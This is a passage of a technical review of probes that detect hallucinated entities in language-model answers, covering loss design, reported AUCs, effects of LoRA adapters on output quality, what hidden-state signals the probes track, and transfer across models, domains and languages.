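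loss = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

Here pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, and yᵢ and yₛ are the labels, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens in a marked entity, whether hallucinated or supported, and 1 for all other tokens. This weighting keeps ordinary words from dominating the loss, since they greatly outnumber the tokens in names and dates.

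Suppose the date is false and the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Before the tenfold weight, the token-wise loss is:

−log 0.1 − log 0.1 − log 0.2 − log 0.8 = 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 6.44

Nearly all of this loss comes from the first three tokens. Reducing it would require the probe to give a higher score to "born", even though that word appears just as often before correct dates. The span-max loss uses only the highest score, 0.8, so it is already low, at −log 0.8 = 0.22.

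If the date were correct, the same scores would give a token-wise loss of 2.04 and a span-max loss of −log(1 − 0.8) = 1.61. A single high score in a supported entity still produces a high loss, so the probe can't lower its loss by giving every entity one high-scoring token.

The span-max loss works poorly at the start of training because it depends only on the highest-scoring token in each span, and the scores are still close to random. If "in" happened to score highest, training would strengthen the probe's response to that word. Obeso and colleagues therefore raise ω gradually from 0 to 1. The token-wise loss trains the probe on all the tokens at first, and the span-max loss later concentrates training on the most informative ones.

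When ω reaches 1 at the end of training, words outside the marked entities no longer affect the loss. The earlier stage trained the probe to give these words low scores, but nothing in the final stage keeps those scores low. The main tests score only marked entities, so they wouldn't show whether the probe had begun to flag ordinary words. This matters for a streaming detector, which has to score every token without knowing where the entities are.

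### Results on long answers

For Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report the following AUCs:

| Test set | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
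| MATH, worked solutions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long answers, even the linear probe outperforms every uncertainty score by at least 0.15. It also takes far less compute than semantic entropy. On LongFact, at a 10% false positive rate, the linear probe reaches 65% recall and the LoRA probe 72%, compared with 39% for semantic entropy.

The probes do as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, even though the training data contained no HealthBench answers. This is good evidence that they work on new medical questions, although the training prompts also included medical topics. Claude labeled both datasets, so any quirk in its labels that the probes learned would raise their scores on both.

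The MATH result is more surprising, because the probes learned from names, dates and citations, not worked solutions. The test also differs because the solutions have no marked entities. Obeso and colleagues instead score each solution by its highest-scoring token and check whether that score predicts a wrong final answer. A long solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token, and hard problems tend to produce longer solutions and more mistakes, so some of the AUC could come from length. The test also doesn't show whether the highest score falls on the faulty step.

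The linear probe doesn't always perform best. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, entropy has an AUC of 0.938 and the probe 0.918. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy detects 86% of the wrong answers and the probe 76%. On MATH, semantic entropy is slightly ahead of the 8B model's probe, at 0.852 against 0.845, but the test has only 500 problems, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

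The LoRA probe beats all the uncertainty scores in both cases, with AUCs of 0.965 and 0.885. With the 70B model on MATH, it has a slightly higher AUC than the linear probe but catches fewer of the wrong solutions at a 10% false positive rate (65% versus 69%).

Probes on three other models performed similarly with much less training data, only 2,000 long answers generated by each model. On LongFact, the linear probes had AUCs of 0.82 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.84 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.85 for Mistral-Small-24B. The LoRA probes reached 0.87 to 0.89.

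*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reports a higher AUC, 0.90, for a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's LongFact answers. But perplexity has an AUC of only 0.46 in the same test, worse than guessing. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, it scored above 0.7 on LongFact for both Llama models. The two papers may be scoring different items, so the higher AUC isn't clear evidence of a better probe.

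Obeso and colleagues also used an automatic tagger to sort the 8B model's entities by type. Dates, people and organizations were the most common. Both probes had an average AUC of about 0.9 and performed about equally well across the types with at least 200 examples, so neither seems to have a serious weakness on, say, dates.

### Asking the model instead

Training a probe takes labeled data and access to the model's hidden states. Asking the model which of its sentences are false would be much simpler. Obeso and colleagues tested this by having a model write an answer, then quoting one of its sentences back to it and asking whether the sentence contained a hallucination. They used only sentences in which the marked entities were all supported or all hallucinated.

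This gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, even though leaving out mixed sentences should have made the long-answer task easier. The 70B model judged its own answers substantially better than the 8B model did. LoRA probes tested on the same long-form sentences outperformed both.

Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA to train each model to answer the question correctly, with labels from the same annotation process, to test whether the models did poorly because they hadn't been trained on what Claude counts as a hallucination. The training improved the results only marginally, so unfamiliarity with the labeling rules doesn't explain most of the gap. This suggests that the hidden states contain information about errors that these models don't use well when asked about those errors.

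The AUC of 0.58 to 0.68 is a poor guide to how well a newer reasoning model could do if it had time to check each sentence. Both models in the experiment date from 2024. They had to answer "Yes" or "No" and weren't trained to reason about the sentence first. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning examples might have improved the results.

### What the adapters do to the model's writing

A LoRA probe changes hidden states that the generator also uses to choose its next token. If the adapters stay active during generation, training them to improve detection can make the answers worse.

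Obeso and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · penalty

They test two penalties. One is the ordinary language-modeling loss, which rewards the model for predicting the next token of the training text. The other is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the modified model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's and is 0 if they are identical. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the modified model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

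To measure the damage, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to compare the modified model's answers with the original's on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of demanding user requests. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe | LongFact AUC | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
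| Linear | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, language-modeling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, language-modeling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.888 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Without a penalty, the model's win rate falls to 35.9% and its MMLU score drops by 7.5 points. A strong KL penalty avoids both losses and lowers the AUC by only 0.004. The remaining divergence of 0.005 is very small, equivalent to shifting the probabilities of two tokens from 50–50 to about 55–45.

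The language-modeling penalty is less reliable because it doesn't compare the model with its original version. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.5 improved the win rate but also increased the KL divergence, which Obeso and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

Obeso and colleagues train LoRA probes by default with a language-modeling penalty at λ = 0.01, and the main results appear to use this setting. With those adapters active, the 8B model won only about a third of its comparisons, so the probe that reached an AUC of 0.894 also damaged the generator. The probe trained with a strong KL penalty reached 0.890, which is a fairer estimate of what a LoRA probe can do inside a working system, and they recommend this kind of penalty in practice. Engineers can also leave the generator unchanged and run the adapted model separately on its text, but this adds a second pass through a large model.

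The 52.8% win rate probably isn't evidence that the adapters improve the model. Its 90% interval, about 51% to 55%, just excludes 50%. But when the KL penalty's weight rises to 0.9999, which should keep the model almost unchanged, the win rate drops to 46.3%, with an interval that also excludes 50%. The win rates seem to vary by more than the intervals account for.

Some of the changes in the model's writing may be useful. When Obeso and colleagues placed the probe at the last layer and used the weak language-modeling penalty, some answers became more cautious. The original 70B model confidently gave the wrong name for a referee, while the modified model also gave a wrong name but added "but I cannot confirm this". In an answer about collagen for knee arthritis, the modified 8B model cited studies and then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. These are selected examples,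 and the researchers saw this behavior only with the probe at the last layer.

### Missed errors and false alarms

The best long-form LoRA probes catch about 70% of hallucinated entities when they wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 100 supported entities and 20 hallucinated ones, such a probe would catch about 14 of the hallucinated entities and wrongly flag 10 supported ones, so about 58% of its flags would be right. If the answer had only five hallucinated entities, the probe would catch three or four of them and still wrongly flag 10 supported ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use, although some of the probes' apparent mistakes are surely errors in Claude's labels.

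The whole approach is weak on relational errors, in which the details are real but the connection between them is wrong. A sample of labeled spans from Obeso and colleagues includes "1667, Leibniz traveled to Paris", but Leibniz made that trip in 1672. A probe trained mainly on short names and dates has fewer such examples to learn from. Under span-max, it also gets credit for a high score anywhere in the phrase, including on "Paris", so a success doesn't show that it located the error.

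The probes sometimes flag errors broader than a single entity. In an answer about a legal case, both the annotating model and the probe flagged the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego". But Obeso and colleagues don't report a separate score for relational errors, so it is unclear how often the probes detect them.

Han and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty by training probes that score whole claims. A claim about Leibniz's journey includes the person, the place and the year, so one score can cover how they fit together. Their method also needs only one sampled answer, unlike semantic entropy. However, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) left these probes out of its token-level comparison because a single score per claim can't be mapped onto individual tokens. A claim-level probe could flag the sentence about Leibniz as probably false, but a reader would still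 have to work out that the year is wrong.

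## What the probes respond to inside the model

In Obeso and colleagues' long-answer tests, the best probes reach an AUC of about 0.9, so hidden states must contain some signal of error. A high AUC doesn't show what that signal is, because a probe learns whatever separates hallucinated tokens from the rest in its training data. The probe might detect that the model has stored little about the subject, that the model is uncertain what to write, or that the statement is false.

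These conditions usually occur together. A model writing about an obscure actor has little to recall, spreads its probability over many birth dates, and picks a wrong one. The three readings make different predictions only in less typical cases, such as a confident falsehood about a famous person.

| Statement | Score if the probe detects unfamiliarity | Score if it detects uncertainty | Score if it detects falsehood |
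|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", written confidently | low | low | high |
| The name of an invented supervisor, repeated confidently | high | low | high |
| A lucky guess about an obscure person | high | high | low |

### Known and unknown entities

There is good causal evidence that models represent familiarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

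For each direction, the researchers took how often it was active on unknown entities and subtracted how often it was active on known ones. They calculated this difference separately for four entity types and chose the direction whose smallest difference was largest, so it had to work for songs as well as for players. In the 2B model, this direction is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while another direction, found the same way, is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

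To test whether these directions affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden state at the entity's last token and at the tokens that close the user's message:

h_new = h + α · d

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2B chat model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player.

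The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so these results could reflect a disruption that never occurs in normal use. A second, more convincing experiment changed the model's weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. Effects in the 9B model and in Llama-3.1-8B were similar but weaker.

The directions also influence recall. Some attention heads carry facts from the entity's name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend more to known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that attention even for famous entities. All of this happens before the model writes an answer, so these directions can't encode whether that answer is true.

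The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* summarizes a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known entities suppress a default refusal. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough eventually produced a refusal. Apparently the model recognized the name but had not learned the answer. The post also reports that Gemma, when prompted in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering still works on this false claim. This result is informal, but it also suggests that recognizing an entity is separate from getting facts about it right.

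The evidence for an uncertainty signal is weaker. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that predicts wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73 just before the answer starts. On ordinary text, it is active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". They didn't alter this direction, so the result is only a correlation.

### Where the signal sits in the answer

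A probe that detected only unfamiliarity should work about as well at the end of the question as in the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared linear probes trained at different positions in four models, two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They let the models answer freely and located the *exact answer tokens*, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The AUCs below are for the two instruction-tuned models.

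| Token the probe reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Much of the probe's signal on TriviaQA is already present at the end of the question, when the probe can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. The signal then weakens as the model writes its introductory words and peaks at the answer, so the probe must also use information about the answer itself. On math problems, this information contributes much more of the signal.

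The extra information may be how typical "Hartford" looks as a correct answer, rather than whether it is true. But Orgad and colleagues also report that their probes can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, sometimes even when the model usually writes the wrong one. Familiarity with the subject can't explain this, because the subject is the same in both cases, and neither can a preference for whatever the model writes most often. This is the study's best evidence for a signal related to truth, although it is correlational. The probes also failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills, so the researchers concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

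### Errors despite knowledge

Comparing errors with correct answers is more informative if the model has the relevant knowledge in both cases. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered each question six times, and it counted as having the knowledge if all six answers were correct and as lacking it if all six were wrong. Llama got 66% of the TriviaQA questions right every time and 31% wrong every time.

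They then asked the known questions again with different instructions. Llama had answered "polar bear" when asked for Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and accurate. Across models and instructions, 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions now got wrong answers, as did 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions, another trivia dataset.

Simhi and colleagues steered the models to check that these errors differ from those caused by ignorance. They subtracted the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of correct answers and added a multiple of the difference in 48 attention heads. Steering can't supply a fact that the model lacks, so it should mainly help when the model knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others. This gap appeared in all three models, but steering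 still failed on most errors of both kinds.

"Knowledge" is a strong word for some of these cases, because the six-answer test showed the model three worked examples, while the later prompts showed only one. A fact that the model recalls only with extra examples may be weakly stored, so a probe could still be responding to how strongly the fact is stored.

The study provides better evidence against the idea that probes measure only uncertainty. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, the model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of the errors it made despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues tested several ways of getting a model to withhold such answers. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on these confident ones, while a linear probe did only slightly worse on them. The probe improved further on confident errors when they made up 65% of the wrong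 answers in its training data. A probe that measured only certainty should have done much worse on them too.

### The case for recall over truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. For example, Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can produce a true statement about where he studied and a false one about where he was born, so the hidden states may look alike.

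They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted the wrong completions by how much they depended on the subject. They measured this by blocking attention to the subject's name and calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. They called an error an *associated hallucination* if blocking attention changed the probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. In one unassociated hallucination, the model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person it has no information about.

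Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers trained and tested detectors separately for each kind, always against correct answers, and report these AUCs:

| What the detector reads | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
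| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views alone detect Llama's unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.87, without access to the model. A probe's success on those errors could therefore come mostly from familiarity. On associated errors, page views and probability do no better than guessing, and the best probe does only moderately better.

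Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse prompts that would otherwise lead to unassociated errors, while still answering the questions it got right. It then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% rate for prompts it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for that type of prompt to only 33%.

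Some of this similarity comes from how the researchers defined the groups. They defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so they acknowledge that similar attention patterns are expected. In a separate check, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, and this affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way.

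The position of the probe may matter more. Their last-token probe appears to read the end of the prompt, just before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues' probes worked best on the answer itself. Simhi and colleagues also read the answer's last token, and they studied errors the model made despite having the right answer available. These differences could explain why Simhi and colleagues' probe did better on confident errors. So the claim that hidden states encode recall instead of truth is well supported just before an answer, but less so for the tokens that a streaming detector scores.

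In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what a probe's verdict depends on after the model has answered. They used 12 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-70B, and four sets of short questions. With "What is the capital of South Carolina?", for example, they blocked attention from later tokens to the question's key words and checked whether the probe's verdict on "Columbia" changed. Blocking attention to random words in the question had little effect.

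The verdict changed for some answers, which tended to be correct and to concern popular entities. For others, the verdict stayed the same, and the probe's score hardly moved even when the researchers removed the whole question, so the probe must have used information in the answer's own text. These answers more often concerned obscure entities.

In another test, Luo and colleagues took correct answers and replaced the subject of the question with one from a different question. The verdicts that depended on the question changed far more often than the others, so the probe was responding to whether the answer fit the subject, beyond just recognizing a famous name. However, a randomly chosen subject usually has no connection to the answer. Chicago is connected to Obama, so a probe could pass this test and still miss the false claim that he was born there. One explanation consistent with both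 studies is that probes partly detect whether the model has stored a strong association between the subject and the answer.

### Errors that a probe is likely to miss

If this explanation is right, the hardest errors to detect will be confident statements that link a well-known subject to something closely associated with it, such as the right city for the wrong event, or a famous paper credited to the wrong researcher in the same field. Leibniz's misdated trip to Paris is probably another, because he did travel there.

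Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues compared three groups of subjects by popularity. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors.

An overall AUC can hide this weakness. Suppose a single probe matched Llama's best results on both kinds of error, 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. Its AUC would be about 0.93 on the least popular group and 0.71 × 0.93 + 0.29 × 0.69 = 0.86 on the most popular. The second figure still looks good, although the probe is weak on nearly a third of that group's errors. A single probe would probably do somewhat worse, because mixing associated errors into the training data lowered the AUC on unassociated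 ones from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

A probe should also miss falsehoods that the model has learned as facts. If the training text repeated a misconception and the model never learned the correction, its hidden states contain no correct version that conflicts with the false one, and better labels wouldn't help. Probes are more promising for errors the model makes despite having learned the correct answer, because that answer is still somewhere in the model and a probe on the answer tokens may pick up the conflict.

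The probes are likely to raise false alarms on true statements about obscure subjects, where the model has guessed correctly or recalls the fact only weakly. Training on Claude's labels could make this worse, since Claude can also mislabel such facts as hallucinated.

All of these predictions come from short questions and sentence completions. In a long answer, the model's earlier sentences may add associations, including false ones. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for associated and unassociated errors. Obeso and colleagues break down their test results by entity type, but this doesn't separate the two kinds of error, because an invented birth date and a real date attached to the wrong event both count as dates.

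## Tests on other models, sizes, domains and languages

Researchers tested most of these probes on text similar to the training text, with the same generator, kind of question and source of labels. A user may need a detector for a different model or subject and have no labeled answers for it. Papers call all such changes "transfer", though the changes differ considerably.

| What changes | Example |
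|---|---|
| The kind of text | Train on long biographies, test on trivia answers |
| The model that wrote the text | A probe on Llama scores an answer by Mistral, which Llama reads |
| The source of the training examples | Train a probe on Mistral's hidden states as Mistral reads labeled answers by Llama |
| The model that the probe is attached to | Copy the weights of a Llama probe onto Qwen |

### Copying a probe onto another model

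Copying a probe's weights from one model to another almost never works. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, but the thousandth number in Llama's hidden state doesn't correspond to the thousandth in Qwen's, because training arranges each model's hidden state differently. Hidden states also often differ in length between models.

*CHORD* (2026) includes a small pilot test with three 8B models (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) whose hidden states have the same length, so a detector's weights could be copied unchanged from one model to another. Three kinds of detector worked well on the model they were trained for but did little better than guessing on the other two.

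A probe can lose accuracy even on the model it was trained on if that model later runs at a different numerical precision. *Grounding Probes* accidentally trained some probes at one precision and ran the model at another, and AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Compressing a model to save memory could therefore require retraining its probe.

### Short answers and long ones

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short trivia answers or long answers, then tested each probe on both kinds of text. The probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC below the trivia-trained probes on trivia. The trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 AUC below the probes trained on long answers when tested on long answers, and adding more trivia to the training data didn't close this gap.

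This is unfortunate, because trivia questions come with answer keys and are much cheaper to label.

Each trivia answer has only one labeled entity, so training on these answers never requires a probe to distinguish true entities from false ones within the same answer. In long answers, some entities also repeat names from earlier sentences. Some of the 0.10 gap may also reflect patterns in Claude's labels that only the probes trained on long answers could learn. Obeso and colleagues ran this comparison only with linear probes, but they expect LoRA probes to behave similarly.

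### Other subjects and tasks

Rewording the prompt had little effect on the probes' performance. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors that a model made under one set of instructions and tested them on errors made under another. The results stayed within 5% of those for probes trained and tested on the same instructions.

Scores drop more when probes are tested on a different set of questions. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on questions within a conversation (CoQA) and questions about particular entities (PopQA). These probes scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on those datasets.

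The least favorable results come from Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* They studied *neurons*, the individual units inside each layer's feed-forward network. Gao and colleagues (2025) had reported that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons are enough to predict whether a model will hallucinate. Vaddi and Vaddi gave each neuron a score:

contribution of neuron j = aⱼ · ‖wⱼ‖

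Here aⱼ is how active the neuron is, and ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the weight vector through which it affects the hidden state. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, so it uses only a few neurons. They did this for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks, with 1,000 questions each. The table gives the average AUC over the five models.

| Trained on | Trivia | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
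|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The average is 0.783 when the training and test tasks match and 0.563 when they don't. The gap appears in all five models and ranges from 0.16 to 0.29, with no clear trend by size. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

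Their domains differ in task as well as subject. The financial task is to judge whether a news sentence is positive or negative, the moral task is to judge everyday behavior, and the code task is to spot security flaws. A wrong answer to any of these counts as a hallucination, even though misjudging the tone of a sentence is very different from inventing a birth date.

On tasks with only a few possible answers, a classifier can also score well just by detecting which answer the model chose. Suppose a model labels 60 sentences "neutral", 6 of them wrongly, and 40 "positive", 20 of them wrongly. A classifier that detected only the chosen word would have an AUC of 0.75. On a task with different answer words, it would do no better than chance, or worse than chance if it happened to associate the right answers with errors. This might explain some of the results below 0.5, such as the AUC of 0.21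 for one model's code classifier on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest instead that some neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

Vaddi and Vaddi attribute the relatively good transfer between law and science to a shared kind of logical reasoning, but both tasks are multiple choice, so the format could also explain it. Some of the individual tests are also small, with between 26 and 264 examples. When they retrained a classifier on the same task with a different random seed, the two sets of selected neurons had an average overlap of only 0.47, where 1 means identical sets. The choice of neurons is therefore somewhat arbitrary even within a task, so finding different neurons for different tasks is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

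Min and colleagues trained their text-reading detector, TokenHD, only on math, but it outperformed GPT-4.1 on science questions and on financial questions that require calculation. These tasks are much closer to math than judging the tone of financial news is, so a subject's name is a poor guide to whether a detector will work on it.

TokenHD did worse on code than on math. The 8B version has a token F1 of 64.6 out of 100 on the Math-500 problems, but only 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming problems. Adding code to the training data raised these two scores to 73.6 and 70.2 without lowering the math score. But it also raised the share of text in correct programs that the detector wrongly flagged, from about 1% to 5% on one set and 6% on the other.

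Min and colleagues also tried training separate detectors for math and code and averaging their weights. This can work when the detectors start from the same model, because their hidden states are still arranged similarly. The averaged detector scored 68.0 and 63.5 on code, but its math score dropped to 48.8. Mixing the training data is clearly better when retraining is feasible.

### English and Arabic

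In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested whether a detector trained on English answers works on Arabic ones, and vice versa. They translated TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, into Arabic and kept the 772 questions that still made sense. Six models answered them in both languages, and GPT-4o labeled the answers.

Their detector doesn't read the hidden states directly. It measures how much the hidden states and attention weights change from layer to layer, adds some statistics on token probabilities, and averages over the answer. A small neural network then gives the whole answer one score. The AUCs were:

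| Model | Arabic only | English to Arabic | English only | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The detector for Phi-4-mini loses almost no performance when it is trained on English and tested on Arabic, or the reverse. For SILMA, which its developers optimized for Arabic, the detector scores below chance in both directions. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a more balanced mix of languages represent English and Arabic more similarly. That fits the results for Phi-4-mini and SILMA, but Aya is also multilingual, and its detector's score on English falls from 0.83 to 0.57 when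 the detector is trained on Arabic.

Arabic token probabilities are systematically lower than English ones, so the researchers also had to rescale the measurements for each language separately to give them the same distribution. The rescaling needs no labels in the new language, but it needs a batch of answers, so a detector could not apply it to the first answer it receives. The tests within one language used a different rescaling method, which may account for some of the differences in the table.

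Alansari and colleagues report that some detectors, surprisingly, did better on an Arabic dataset when trained on a different Arabic dataset. On HalluScore, a set of questions written for Arabic, Phi-4-mini's detector had an AUC of 0.57 after training on HalluScore itself and 0.72 after training on the translated TruthfulQA. But nearly all the HalluScore answers appear to be wrong. The detector's F1 of 97.77 out of 100 is exactly what it would get by flagging all 206 test answers if only nine were correct. With so few correct answers, a few unusual ones can change the AUC a lot.

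### Reading another model's text

A probe can score text from a different model without copying any weights. The probe is attached to an *observer model*, which processes the finished or unfinished answer as if it had generated it, and the probe uses the observer's hidden states. This takes extra computation, but it also works for commercial models whose hidden states are unavailable.

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own long answers, then tested every probe on all five models' answers. A probe's AUC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. All five models answered the same test prompts and Claude labeled all the answers, so the test sets differed little except in which model wrote the text.

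Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models performed better regardless of which model wrote the text, and that every probe performed better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. They suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a small model never learned, so a probe on the small model can't distinguish them from hallucinations.

Larger observers may also do better because their probes have more trainable weights, as Obeso and colleagues acknowledge. They used the same adapter settings for every model, which adds more weights to a larger model. For square matrices as wide as the hidden state, the probe on Llama-3.3-70B has about five times as many trainable weights as the one on Llama-3.1-8B, because the matrices are twice as wide and more layers have adapters.

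*Grounding Probes* partly removes this problem. Its probes reduce every observer's hidden state to 512 numbers before classifying it, so the final classifiers have the same number of trained weights. AUC still rose with the size of the Qwen2.5 observer, but only from 0.879 for the 3B model to 0.894 for the 14B one. However, these observers' input included the source document, so they needed less stored knowledge.

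*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested observers on trivia, where stored knowledge matters more. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, was typically the best detector, even for answers by other models, and smaller observers generally did worse on text from stronger generators. These results agree with both size effects that Obeso and colleagues found. Neither study shows how much of a large observer's advantage would remain if all the probes had the same number of trainable weights.

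The other effect, that text from larger models is harder to check, may also be due to the kind of errors it contains. A small model is more likely to invent a whole career, while a large one might get a single date wrong. Min and colleagues' results on math suggest this. Their 8B detector, trained on solutions by GPT-4o-mini, scored only 41.4 on solutions by Gemini-2.0-Flash. Retraining it on a mixture that included Gemini's solutions raised the score only to 42.5. If the problem had been an unfamiliar writing style, the added examples should have helped more. Gemini's errors are probably harder to find, or harder to label consistently.

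### Reusing another model's labeled answers

Obeso and colleagues also trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B's hidden states as the model processed labeled answers written by Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's AUC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers.

This could save money, because labeling 2,000 long answers costs about $1,400 at Claude's price and a team could reuse the same set each time it changed models. The result comes from only one pair of models, though, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* reports that patterns specific to the generator do help detection.

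### Observers that check answers against a document

The probes in *Grounding Probes* test for ungrounded content. An observer model reads the source document, the question and the answer, and the probe averages the model's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle. The probe gives one score for the whole answer, so it can't show which words are unsupported.

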